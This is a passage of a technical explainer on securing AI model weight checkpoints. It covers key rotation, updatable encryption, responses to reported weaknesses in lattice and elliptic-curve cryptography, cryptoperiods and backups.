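QUICKeR, built by Lim and colleagues, handles both cases. Every stored file carries a version number and the identifier of its root key. The server prepares the new ciphertext separately, then checks the version number and abandons the update if someone has saved a newer version. Otherwise, it replaces the file, the wrapped key and the identifier in one step, so a reader always gets a matching set. A reader who fetched a file just before the old root key disappeared fetches it again. For a 4 TB checkpoint,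 replacing everything in one step requires room for a second copy until the update finishes.

Lim and colleagues compared ordinary re-encryption, in which a separate machine downloads each file and uploads it again, with a method in which the server adds layers of AES. They chose layering because the other schemes were too slow. When a file reaches its layer limit, which might be 64, QUICKeR rewrites the whole file.

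Updatable encryption was only slightly faster than ordinary re-encryption. With one thread updating 500 GB of 1 MB files, ordinary re-encryption took just under 70 minutes and adding layers took about an hour. At those rates, 4 TB would take a little over nine hours with re-encryption and about eight with layers. Layers also slowed normal reading and writing more, because readers had to remove them. All the machines in this test were large and had fast connections, so moving the data took little time. When the researchers gave the server a slow connection instead, every file that ordinary re-encryption moved took capacity away from users, while adding layers barely affected them.

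Ordinary re-encryption also had a security advantage, because it creates no token for someone with an old key to find. Lim and colleagues estimate that either method could handle a petabyte, equivalent to 250 checkpoints, in a month with four update machines.

### When is this better than a rewrite?

A developer that stores the checkpoint in its own data center usually doesn't move the ciphertext to a new key without decrypting it. The developer can decrypt and re-encrypt 4 TB in minutes and then load the model at full speed, and no token exists that could undo the change.

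The case for changing keys without decrypting is stronger when an outside company stores the file and the developer reaches it over a slow connection. At 100 megabits per second, downloading the checkpoint takes 3.7 days, and uploading it again adds another 3.7 days if the connection can't do both at once. With layers of AES, Lim and colleagues' measurements show that the developer downloads an 84-byte header and uploads a 184-byte token. The provider's share of the work takes about 20 minutes on one core.

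Even then, the developer could instead rent a machine next to the storage and do an ordinary rewrite there. That takes about as long and costs a few dollars, but the rented machine handles the data keys and the unencrypted weights. The choice therefore depends less on speed than on whether the developer trusts any machine on the provider's premises with an unencrypted model. A developer that already runs the model there has accepted that risk and gains little by avoiding it for 20 minutes a year. Updatable encryption is most useful to a developer that uses the provider only for backups and so hasn't already taken that risk.

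For those backups, layers of AES are the best fit. They use the same cipher as the original file and avoid elliptic curves, which a quantum computer would break. The server can add a layer to a checkpoint that the developer encrypted years ago with ordinary AES, whereas schemes based on F would first require a full rewrite. If the provider won't run the extra software, a rented machine can, since it would handle only ciphertext and layer keys. Slow decryption matters little for a file that the developer may never open again. If the developer does load the checkpoint, it can remove all the layers and store a fresh copy under a single new key.

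## What if the algorithm fails rather than the key?

If someone finds a fast way to solve the mathematical problem behind one of the algorithms protecting a checkpoint, an attacker can obtain the checkpoint without stealing a key or any shares. This became a practical concern in November and December 2026, although much of what researchers found is still secret.

### What the companies and agencies disclosed

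On November 30, Anthropic published results about lattices, which it had shown to several outside cryptographers two weeks earlier. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and two of NIST's post-quantum standards depend on them: ML-KEM, which can wrap keys, and ML-DSA, which is used for signatures. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the main result as a quantum algorithm that attacks structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes encryption more efficient.

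The running time is roughly n raised to the power log n times a polynomial in k, where n is the size of each structured component and k is the number of components. For a fixed k, this grows far more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ. Doubling n from 256 to 512 raises 2ⁿ from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹², but raises n to the power log n only from 2⁶⁴ (256⁸) to 2⁸¹ (512⁹). ML-KEM, however, keeps n at 256 and gets its higher security levels from a larger k. The review group estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest version this way. Older attacks would need far fewer operations, and even those are far out of reach.

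The group expects others to improve the attack soon, but nobody knows whether the improvements will matter for real key sizes. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Scott Aaronson, who thinks this may depend strongly on whether someone can reduce the effect of k. Anthropic found no faster attack for ordinary computers and none on unstructured lattices.

The second set of findings is secret. On December 2, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms. It told them in its guidance to look for several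 older methods, including pairing-based cryptography and all elliptic curves except two large ones, P-384 and P-521. Matishak and Martin (2026) pointed out in *Feds* that the NSA doesn't say in the guidance that any of these methods is broken or weakened. None of them had been approved for such systems anyway.

Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the list that someone had found an attack that runs on ordinary computers and breaks 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256 and Curve25519, which protect much of the internet. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA, so the list might have looked the same without a new attack. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, noted that the NSA usually approves one algorithm of each kind, so an algorithm missing from the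 list isn't necessarily insecure.

Google's decision a day later fits Valsorda's reading better. According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), the browser will stop trusting P-256 keys of certificate authorities, the organizations that vouch for websites, on March 15, 2027, which gives websites a little over three months to replace the affected certificates. Google mentioned "emerging attacks" without describing one. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken, with the caution that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than most people do.

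On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name any algorithm or publish their methods, but they said the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. NIST (2026) had said two days earlier that it remained confident in those standards. Both companies now plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

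Nobody has said publicly which algorithm is affected or what resources an attack would require. A developer can still act on the suspicion about 256-bit curves, since replacing them in a key-storage system takes little work. How much else has to change depends on where the running example uses each algorithm.

### The weights under AES

The 4 TB file is the safest. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported a new attack on round-reduced AES. AES-256 scrambles each block of data in 14 rounds, and cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's security margin. Anthropic said the attack affected no systems in use.

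The December statements named no algorithm, so they don't explicitly rule out a failure of AES. But the remedy they urged replaces only public-key algorithms and would not help if AES had failed. Quantum computers also pose a limited threat to AES. The best known general quantum attack, Grover's algorithm, would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps to find a 256-bit key.

If AES did fail, the developer would have to process all 4 TB but might not have to decrypt it. A server could add a second layer of encryption over the first, as in Boneh and colleagues' layered scheme, using ChaCha20, a cipher with a different internal design. The file would then stay secret as long as one of the two ciphers remained unbroken. Using both ciphers from the start would also work, but every load would require a second decryption, which seems excessive when AES has withstood 25 years of study.

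### The wrapped data key

The data key is more exposed because developers may wrap it with public-key encryption. The table gives the size of one wrapped data key under four methods.

| Method | Size | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| AES Key Wrap | 40 bytes | A failure of AES |
| P-256 elliptic curve | 73 bytes | A fast way to take discrete logarithms on the curve, or a large quantum computer |
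| RSA, 3,072 bits | 384 bytes | A fast way to factor large numbers, or a large quantum computer |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 1,608 bytes | A far better attack on structured lattices |

Sources disagree about whether RSA is affected. In *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), Steven Bellovin took the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI systems had made no progress on factoring. According to Soghoian, Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected.

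The earlier toy example shows how an attack would work. The public number was 25, and the wrapped data key was the pair 256 and 143, modulo 389. An attacker who can take discrete logarithms finds that 256 is 16², so the random number was 2. The attacker then computes 25² = 236 and divides 143 by 236 to get the data key, 55, which opens one checkpoint. Taking the discrete logarithm of 25 instead gives the root key, 42, which opens every checkpoint whose data key it wraps.

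Rewrapping with a sound algorithm replaces the stored pair, but anyone who copied 256 and 143 earlier can still work out 55. The developer therefore also has to re-encrypt the 4 TB, as after the theft of a root key.

Attackers can collect such material now and wait for the algorithm to fail. Bellovin points out that the NSA has secrets to keep for 75 years or more, while most people don't. Model weights probably need to stay secret for much less time, since newer models overtake old ones within a few years. An attack that needs a large quantum computer might therefore come too late to be of much use to a thief, but an attack on 256-bit curves that runs on ordinary computers might come while the weights are still valuable.

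### Public numbers that contain the root key

Some systems also publish a value derived from the root key. Feldman's commitments, which let shareholders check their shares, include g raised to the power of the root key. In the toy example that is 25 again, and an attacker who can compute discrete logarithms can recover the root key, 42, from it without stealing any shares. Refreshing and resharing don't help, because the value is the same in every epoch. If the shareholders posted it on a blockchain, nobody can delete it.

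Pedersen's commitments don't have this weakness. Suppose his second public number, h, is 16¹⁰, and a dealer commits to the key 42 with the random number 5. Someone who can take discrete logarithms learns only that the key plus ten times the random number is 92, modulo 97. Every possible key fits that equation with some random number. For example, a key of 2 fits with a random number of 9.

Such an attacker could still cheat, but only while a refresh is under way. If the attack appears years later, the old commitments are harmless, and the shareholders only need a different way to check the next refresh.

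Changing the commitment scheme isn't enough if the shareholders unwrap data keys jointly, because their public key is the same number that Feldman's method reveals. In that case, replacing the algorithm requires creating a new root key and rewrapping every data key.

The sharing method itself can stay, since it doesn't depend on a hard mathematical problem.

### Recorded traffic

Shareholders normally encrypt the values they send one another, often with keys they agree on using elliptic curves. Someone who records that traffic and breaks the curve later can read it all.

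The consequences are worst for resharing. When shareholder 5 left, shareholder 1 sent the values 27, 38 and 53 to shareholders 2, 3 and 4. These lie on a quadratic whose constant term is shareholder 1's share, so anyone who reads them can compute 6 × 27 − 8 × 38 + 3 × 53 = 17. The messages from shareholders 2 and 3 reveal their shares, 70 and 7, in the same way, and the three shares together give the root key.

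A recorded refresh reveals less, because the dealt polynomials have no constant term. But it does reveal how much each share changed, so an attacker can update a stolen share for use in later epochs. If the attacker can read every refresh, the ten-year chance of theft in the earlier calculation rises from 1.2% back to 32%.

Each time the developer loads the model, the hardware security module may send the unwrapped data key to a server over the network. This may be the most valuable message for an attacker to record, even though it doesn't involve shares, because the recording could give them the data key directly.

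Signatures are different, because nobody can go back and forge an order that a module has already carried out, and old signatures leak nothing. If shareholders authorize each use of the root key by signing, the developer has to replace their signing keys before an attack becomes practical, and the module must stop accepting the old algorithm. Valsorda says that authentication in general is secure only once no vulnerable key remains on the list of trusted keys.

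### Schemes that convert ciphertext

Several methods for moving ciphertext to a new key depend on the same mathematics. Blaze and colleagues' proxy scheme relies on discrete logarithms, and Ateniese and colleagues' scheme uses pairings, which the NSA told operators to look for. Both schemes are practical only for the wrapped data key, so breaking either would have the same effect as breaking any other public-key wrapping.

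With ReCrypt, the secrecy of the weights themselves depends on an elliptic curve. An attacker who can take discrete logarithms on the curve and guess one block of the file, such as part of a standard header, can work out the data key and read the rest. RISE and SHINE also encrypt file contents with this kind of mathematics, so a break would expose every copy of a checkpoint even if all the wrapped keys were safe.

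The lattice scheme by Boneh and colleagues avoids curves, but it uses structured lattices with a single component (k = 1). Anthropic's algorithm scales best when k is small, so an improved version would probably threaten this scheme before it threatened ML-KEM. That is another reason to prefer layers of AES, which rely on neither curves nor lattices.

### Wrapping with two unrelated algorithms

The advice to hurry toward post-quantum algorithms surprised Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, because those algorithms are relatively new. New designs do fail. Anthropic's July work also significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. Hybrid wrapping lets a developer use a new algorithm without relying on it alone:

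1. The computer uses the first algorithm's public key to create a random 32-byte secret and a ciphertext that carries it.
2. It does the same with the second algorithm.
3. It hashes the two secrets and both ciphertexts together to get a wrapping key.
4. It wraps the data key under that key with AES and stores the result with the two ciphertexts.

An attacker has to recover both secrets to compute the wrapping key. Wrapping the data key separately under each algorithm and storing both results would be a mistake, because an attacker could then recover the data key by breaking only the weaker algorithm.

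The most widely available hybrid is X25519MLKEM768, which combines Curve25519 with ML-KEM. Google recommends it for web connections, and Valsorda notes that the NSA now permits it, contrary to the agency's earlier position. It suits the connections between shareholders, where wide support matters. It is less attractive for a data key that may stay in storage for years, because a quantum computer would break the Curve25519 half, and if Valsorda is right, an ordinary computer might too, leaving ML-KEM as the only protection.

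The Cryptography Incident Review Group encourages hybrids of schemes with different mathematical foundations and advises choosing the highest security level an application can support. Stored files can support almost any scheme, including Classic McEliece, which descends from a 1978 design that uses error-correcting codes instead of lattices. One version has a ciphertext of only 208 bytes but a public key of about 1 MB, which is awkward for a website that must send it to every visitor but tiny next to a 4 TB checkpoint. Combined with ML-KEM-1024, this version would produce a wrapped data key of 1,568 + 208 + 40 = 1,816 bytes, or 1.8 MB for a thousand checkpoints.

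Split control is the harder problem. Three shareholders can jointly decrypt with an elliptic curve using a few exponentiations, but ML-KEM's decryption includes rounding and hashing, which are much harder to compute on shares. The simplest solution is to split a 32-byte seed among the five shareholders and have the hardware security module rebuild it and derive both private keys. Alternatively, the shareholders could jointly decrypt the elliptic-curve half while the module keeps the ML-KEM key. This still requires three shareholders, but if the elliptic curve is broken, an intruder in the module can unwrap data keys without any of them.

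### Avoiding public keys altogether

A developer can also wrap the data key with AES alone. None of the results from November or December is known to affect this, and the wrapped key is only 40 bytes long. The shareholders also need to avoid public-key encryption among themselves, or recorded traffic could still expose the root key. Five people can manage this by having each pair install a shared symmetric key in person, which takes ten keys in all. They can reshare the root key with Xing and colleagues' symmetric protocol if they accept its lower tolerance for compromised shareholders.

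This is inconvenient because every save then requires the root key. To avoid this, the module can generate a thousand data keys in a single session and output each one in both plain and wrapped form. The training system uses a new pair for each save and erases the plain key afterwards. An intruder in that system could steal the unused plain keys, 32 KB in total, so a smaller supply is safer.

Symmetric wrapping is the simplest and probably the safest choice for a developer that rarely saves checkpoints. A developer that saves them constantly will want a public key, which should be a hybrid.

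### Making an algorithm replaceable

Any algorithm chosen today may not last, so the system should let the developer replace one algorithm without rebuilding everything else. NIST calls this crypto agility. For stored checkpoints, it depends mostly on a few design decisions.

Every wrapped data key needs a label that identifies its algorithm and root key, so that software can handle both old and new wrappings during a changeover. The module should keep its own list of permitted algorithms. Otherwise, someone who controls the storage could change a label to make the module use a broken algorithm again.

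Splitting a seed also helps, because the module can use a one-way function to derive a separate private key for each algorithm. Someone who breaks the elliptic curve gets only the curve's private key and can't work back to the seed. The module can then derive a key for the replacement algorithm from the same seed, and the five shareholders keep their shares. However, if the shareholders check those shares with Feldman's commitments on a breakable curve, someone who breaks the curve can recover the seed from the commitments.

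Hardware is harder to change. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance stressed replaceability because systems bought now may use the same cryptography for years. A hardware security module that can't accept new algorithms through an update would have to be replaced, and these modules are designed to make it difficult to move a root key out.

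After the lattice papers appeared, Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised people already using ML-KEM to do nothing for now, because a mistake during a rushed change was a greater risk than the attack. A developer can prepare for a later change by moving one unimportant checkpoint to a different algorithm and loading it again.

### Forty bytes or four terabytes

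The table shows what each failure would require for one checkpoint. The last column assumes that an attacker copied the old wrapped data key or recorded the relevant traffic but doesn't yet have the encrypted file.

| What fails | What the developer replaces | If an attacker kept old material |
|---|---|---|
| Public-key wrapping | Root key and wrapped data key, under 2 KB | Data key and file, 4 TB |
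| Feldman commitments | Root key and wrapped data key, 40 bytes with AES wrapping | Data key and file, 4 TB |
| Pedersen commitments | The checking method for the next refresh | Nothing more |
| Signatures on orders | The signing keys that the module accepts | Nothing more |
| Encryption of network traffic | Connection keys, a few KB | Root key, data key and file, 4 TB |
| AES on the file | The file, 4 TB | The file, 4 TB |
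| ReCrypt, SHINE or lattice masks on the file | The file, 4 TB | The file, 4 TB |

For most failures, the work needed to recover depends on whether anyone could have copied the encrypted data key, which is only a few dozen bytes. A developer that stored the wrapped data key beside the file, or sent data keys over connections protected only by a 256-bit curve, can't rule that out. Re-encrypting the whole file costs little, so a developer with valuable weights has little reason to risk skipping it.

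The developer has to put the new wrapping method and the new connections in place before creating the first new data key. If the developer re-encrypts the file first and wraps the new data key with the old algorithm, an attacker can copy that wrapped key too, and rewriting the 4 TB file adds no protection.

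## When should a key be changed?

Some reasons to change a key are obvious, such as a stolen laptop, the departure of someone who holds a share of the key, or a broken algorithm. It is harder to decide whether to change a key that nobody suspects has been compromised. Organizations usually settle this by giving each key a cryptoperiod, the length of time it may be used.

### What NIST recommends

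NIST's main guidance on the subject is SP 800-57 Part 1, *Recommendation for Key Management*, now in Revision 5 (Barker, 2020). It divides a symmetric key's cryptoperiod, the time the key may be used, into an encryption period and a decryption period, which can last longer. For both data-encryption and key-wrapping keys, it recommends encrypting for at most two years and decrypting for at most three years after that. A key that encrypts large volumes of data quickly, such as one protecting a busy network link, should encrypt for only a day or a week.

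The December 2025 draft of Revision 6 of *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025) treats stored data separately. It keeps the old limits for data in transit but drops them for keys like those in the running example.

| Key and use | Revision 5 | Draft of Revision 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Data key, encrypting | Up to 2 years | Limited by the amount of data |
| Data key, decrypting | Up to 3 more years | As long as the data must stay available or secret |
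| Root key, wrapping | Up to 2 years | Limited by the number of keys it wraps |
| Root key, unwrapping | Up to 3 more years | As long as anyone needs the wrapped keys |

Public comments on the draft closed on February 5, 2026. NIST's *News & Updates* lists no final version between late June and October 22, so Revision 5 probably still applies.

The draft fits stored weights better. A data key does all its encrypting in the minutes when a training job saves the checkpoint, and after that it only decrypts. Under a strict reading of Revision 5, the developer would have to re-encrypt the checkpoint every three to five years, even if nobody had touched it. (Barker also accepts that a data key must last until someone re-encrypts or destroys the data, and calls all the periods rough guidelines.)

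Barker and Barker suggest that one data key should encrypt no more than, for example, a single file, so that a stolen key doesn't expose vast amounts of data. Using one data key per checkpoint meets that limit, though a single checkpoint contains everything the thief wants. Barker and Barker don't say how many data keys one wrapping key should encrypt. A developer with 1,000 checkpoints could use ten root keys instead of one, so that a leak while the module was using one of them would expose 100 data keys instead of 1,000. But if the same five people hold the shares of all ten root keys, an attacker who steals the shares of three of those people still gets everything.

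PCI DSS, the payment-card standard, requires a defined cryptoperiod for each type of key but leaves its length to the key's owner. AWS's automatic rotation defaults to one year, which is stricter than Barker's two years for encrypting. It is looser for decrypting, because AWS keeps the old key material indefinitely.

Barker and Barker base their suggested periods more on how well organizations control access to keys than on the strength of the ciphers. They suggest one year instead of two mainly because the shorter period gives an intruder less time to reach the key. Their other factors include staff turnover, the number of copies of the key, the attacker's resources and how people install a new key. For model weights, these factors conflict. The attackers may be well funded, which favors short periods, but the root key is in guarded hardware and people have to replace it by hand, which favors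 long ones.

### The case for a schedule

The strongest argument for changing keys on a schedule is that it limits the damage from a theft even if nobody notices it. Barker and Barker call an undetected compromise the worst kind. Suppose a developer saves 100 checkpoints a year, and someone secretly copies the root key in the first year. If the developer uses that root key for ten years, the thief can unwrap the data keys of 1,000 checkpoints. With a new root key every year, the thief can unwrap only those of the first 100, unless they also steal later root keys. Google Cloud recommends regular rotation for this reason.

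Changing keys on a schedule also limits how much data encrypted under one key a codebreaker can collect. This matters little for model weights, since AES could safely encrypt millions of such checkpoints under a single key.

A better reason to change keys regularly is practice. A team that replaces its root key every year knows who holds the shares, how the module works and which checkpoints depend on the key. Without that practice, it would have to learn all this during the emergency that follows a theft, perhaps after the only engineer who understood the system has left.

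### The case for waiting for evidence

AWS advises customers not to rotate keys in its key service unless a rule requires it. Rotating any key on a schedule can't undo a leak that has already happened.

NIST advises websites not to make users change their passwords periodically, but to force a change when there is evidence of a compromise. One reason is that people who must keep inventing passwords choose weak ones. This reason doesn't apply to keys, because a computer generates them at random.

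A more relevant objection to frequent key changes is that each one can go wrong. Barker generally favors short cryptoperiods, but warns that they can backfire when people distribute keys by hand or when a mistake could cut off access to the data. A few well-controlled changes may then be safer than many careless ones. This applies directly to a root key split among five people, because the split is meant to keep any one person or machine from using the key alone.

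The earlier model of share theft, which assumes a 5% yearly chance of compromise for each shareholder, can show how much this matters. The table adds the chance that a refresh accidentally destroys the root key. Nobody has measured that chance, so the last two columns show two guesses. All figures cover ten years.

| Refresh interval | Theft of the key | Loss, if 1 refresh in 1,000 fails | Loss, if 1 in 10,000 fails |
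|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 3.9% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| One year | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Six months | 0.3% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| One month | 0.009% | 11% | 1.2% |

If theft and loss are equally bad, the best refresh interval in the table at the higher failure rate is a year, though six months is almost as good. At the lower failure rate, the best is six months. A monthly refresh beats a yearly one only if fewer than about 1 in 9,000 refreshes fail. Five machines running well-tested software might achieve that, but five people probably wouldn't unless they tested the new shares before erasing the old ones.

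### A key that outlived its schedule

In 2023, attackers used an old Microsoft key to read the email of senior US officials, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. Investigators linked the attackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major security failures, described the intrusion in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

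The stolen key signed tokens, which an email server accepts as proof that a user has logged in. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. The company changed the signing keys for business accounts automatically, but changed those for consumer accounts by hand, and not often. In 2021, after a major outage linked to this manual process, it stopped changing the consumer keys, and no system warned staff when a key was getting old.

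In May 2023, Storm-0558 began forging tokens with the key. A separate flaw let these tokens open business and government accounts as well as consumer ones. The attackers got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The board concluded that the key would no longer have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept changing keys by hand, finished automating the process or set up alerts for old keys. It listed regular, automated key rotation among the best practices it found at cloud companies.

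This supports a schedule, but Microsoft never found out how or when the key was stolen, so the attackers might have been able to steal its replacement in the same way. Microsoft suspects a connection with a break-in between April and August 2021 but has no specific evidence. If the attackers had stolen a replacement key created in March 2021, it would have expired before May 2023 on a one-year or two-year schedule, but not on a three-year one, the longest that Barker recommends for signing keys.

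Waiting for evidence of theft before changing the key worked poorly in this case. The first sign of the theft was the misuse of the key, about seven years after Microsoft created it. The warning came from a customer, the State Department, which had written its own alert using a log that Microsoft provided only with a more expensive license. Microsoft acted quickly once it had the evidence. The State Department reported the intrusion on June 16, and Microsoft had blocked the forged tokens by June 27. The attackers switched to phishing almost immediately.

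Both sides can cite the outage. It shows that changing a key can disrupt a service, but the Microsoft process that failed was manual and rarely used. Stopping these key changes avoided another outage but left an old key valid indefinitely.

### Why a data key is different

A signing key is useful only while someone accepts its signatures. When Microsoft stopped accepting the 2016 key, the attackers' copy became useless, although they kept the emails they had already downloaded. A data key works without anyone's acceptance, so a thief who has both the key and the encrypted checkpoint can decrypt the checkpoint on their own computer, and the developer can't stop them.

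Decrypting a stolen checkpoint also leaves no trace for the owner to find, whereas the forged tokens appeared in the email system's logs. Evidence of a leaked data key therefore has to come from earlier events, such as an unexplained unwrapping request in the module's log or a large transfer out of the storage system.

Signing keys and data keys also need different treatment when they are retired. Barker tells organizations to destroy a private signing key at the end of its cryptoperiod. In Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, Ryan Galluzzo of NIST gives similar advice about the keys that sign login tokens. But destroying a data key before re-encrypting the checkpoint would make the checkpoint unreadable.

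NIST finalized separate guidance for those signing keys in September 2026. The draft, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), recommended validity periods that depend on how an organization uses the key, such as whether it serves more than one customer.

In the running example, the closest parallel to the Storm-0558 key is a shareholder's signing key, if the module accepts signed orders to unwrap data keys. Replacing such a key takes little effort and stops the old one from working, so it should be done every year or two, and the module should reject expired keys automatically.

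### Separate triggers for each operation

Refreshing shares, rewrapping data keys and re-encrypting files deal with different kinds of theft, so they need different triggers. The intervals below are judgments based on the calculations in this and earlier sections, not an official standard.

| Operation | On a schedule | As soon as someone suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Refreshing the shares | Every six to twelve months | The theft or loss of one or two shares |
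| Rewrapping under a new root key | Every one to two years | Exposure of the root key, or of three shares from one epoch |
| Re-encrypting the file | Yearly for copies in daily use, never for archives | Exposure of the data key, or of the root key and the wrapped data key |

The group should also reshare the root key as soon as a shareholder leaves. If an algorithm fails, whatever it protected must be replaced.

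Share refresh is the operation best suited to a schedule, because thieves can collect shares slowly and unnoticed. Regular refreshes also help because, as Barker notes, keys held in memory for a long time can become "burned in", leaving traces after erasure, and updating shares frequently reduces this problem.

Creating a new root key every year or two limits how many checkpoints a single undetected theft of a root key can expose. Rewrapping the older data keys in the same session adds little work and lets the developer retire the old root key after finding every checkpoint that depends on it.

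The decision to re-encrypt should depend more on how many times a data key has been used than on its age. A data key that stays wrapped for ten years gets no weaker unless an algorithm fails or someone obtains the root key. But each time a server loads the model, the unwrapped data key passes through its memory. If 200 servers each reload the model once a week, the key is exposed in this way more than 10,000 times a year, and a leak on any server could go unnoticed.

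A developer can reduce this risk by using one data key for the copy that servers load and another for the archive. It can then re-encrypt the servers' copy with a new key every year, or whenever it installs a new version of the model, without re-encrypting the archive. This helps against a thief who has copied the 32-byte key but hasn't yet copied the 4 TB of encrypted weights.

A developer who suspects a leak should re-encrypt if the suspected leak is more dangerous than the re-encryption job, which briefly exposes both the weights and the new data key. This will usually be true once there is a specific reason for suspicion, such as malware on a server that loaded the model. The expense matters less. The earlier estimate was $28 per checkpoint, while GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million to train. If a theft would cost the developer that much, re-encryption would be worth the money even with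 a 1 in 2.8 million chance of preventing one.

Every scheduled change also needs a deadline. The key management software should record when the developer last changed each key and alert more than one person when a change is overdue. If the team postpones a change after an outage, as Microsoft did, it should set a new date at the same time.

### Models kept for decades

For some models, losing the key is a greater danger than theft. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve, for at least as long as the company exists, the weights of all its publicly released models and of all models it puts to significant internal use from then on. If Anthropic encrypts those weights and loses every copy of the key, it will have broken the promise even if the encrypted files survive intact.

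As newer models overtake an older one, stealing it becomes less valuable, but losing it does no less harm if someone has promised to keep it. The developer therefore has less and less reason to change the model's keys often. Re-encrypting every three to five years would mean five to nine rewrites over 30 years, each with some chance of a mistake. Under the draft of Revision 6, the developer could keep the same data key throughout unless the key was exposed or its algorithm weakened.

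Leaving everything untouched would be worse. If each of five shareholders has a 5% chance per year of losing their share and nobody replaces lost shares, the chance of losing at least three within 30 years is 93%. Checking and repairing the shares every year reduces that chance to 3.4%, which is still high for something the developer has promised to keep.

Adding shareholders reduces the risk of loss further, but makes theft easier:

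| Arrangement, with yearly refresh and repair | Loss of the key in 30 years | Theft of the key in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Any three of five | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Any three of seven | 0.02% | 11% |

An 11% chance of theft would be unacceptable for a new model, but it may be reasonable for one that has been obsolete for 20 years, in exchange for a much smaller chance of loss. The developer can start by requiring three of five shares, then reshare to three of seven once the model would be worth little to a thief. These figures again assume that accidents and thefts are independent.

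Regular tests matter more for an archived model than new keys do. Once a year, three shareholders can unwrap the data key inside the module and decrypt a few segments. A different three should take part each time, so that the tests eventually cover every share. Every few years, the developer should decrypt the whole file and compare its hash with the original, because the stored weights can be damaged even if the key still works. A security module bought today is unlikely to last 30 years, so the developer has to move the root key to a new module while the old one still works.

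## Does rotation help if old copies and backups survive?

Every key change leaves old material behind, such as last year's shares, the previous wrapped data key or the old 4 TB encrypted file. Boneh and colleagues define key rotation as re-encrypting the data and overwriting the old ciphertext, so by their definition a developer who leaves the old file on a tape hasn't finished rotating the key.

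The table shows whether something an attacker took before the change would still help them read the weights afterward. In the first three columns, the developer has changed the working copies, but the old versions survive in a backup that the attacker might reach. In the columns marked "destroy", the developer has destroyed every old version they control. The attacker keeps their own copies in every column. "All three" means new shares, a new root key and a new data key.

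| What the attacker took | Refresh | Rewrap | Re-encrypt | Refresh, destroy | Rewrap, destroy | Re-encrypt, destroy | All three, destroy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted file only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| File and wrapped data key | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| One or two shares | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Root key | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
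| Data key without the file | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Data key and file | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plain weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

As long as old versions survive, key rotation, share refresh and re-encryption can't make what the attacker has stolen useless. They may still make the attack harder, because the attacker now has to find the right backup.

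An attacker with two shares needs a third from the same epoch to reconstruct the root key. After a refresh, such a share exists only in backups, so destroying those backups stops the attacker from doing so. Replacing the root key also makes the two shares useless, provided that the data key wrapped under the old root key is gone. Re-encrypting the file changes neither the root key nor its shares, so the attacker still needs only one more share.

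A share refresh doesn't stop someone who has stolen the root key itself. After a rewrap, they can still open the current file with one backup of the old wrapped data key, because rewrapping doesn't change the data key. Re-encryption alone doesn't stop them either, because the stolen root key also unwraps the new data key.

A thief who has the data key but not the file can still decrypt the current file if they obtain it after a refresh or a rewrap. Re-encryption prevents this, but the stolen key still decrypts older copies. For example, an engineer might copy the 32-byte data key in the first year and leave. Even if the developer re-encrypts the checkpoint in the second year, an engineer who gets hold of a first-year backup tape in the fifth year can decrypt it.

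An attacker who has only the encrypted file still needs its data key to read it. Refreshing and rewrapping both keep the old data key in use, so anyone who later steals the current keys can open the stolen file. Re-encryption replaces that data key. If the developer then destroys the old key and every wrapped copy before the attacker gets the key, the stolen 4 TB file stays unreadable. The developer can do this without access to the stolen file.

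An attacker who copied both the file and its wrapped data key is harder to stop. If the developer only re-encrypts the file under a new data key, the unchanged root key can still unwrap the attacker's copy of the old one. Replacing only the root key also fails, because the new root key then wraps the same data key, which still decrypts the stolen file. The developer has to replace both keys and destroy the old root key. AWS's automatic rotation keeps the old key material, so a later intruder with permission to use the root key can still unwrap a data key copied years before.

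Against someone who has both the data key and the file, or the plain weights, no operation does anything.

### The stolen LastPass vaults

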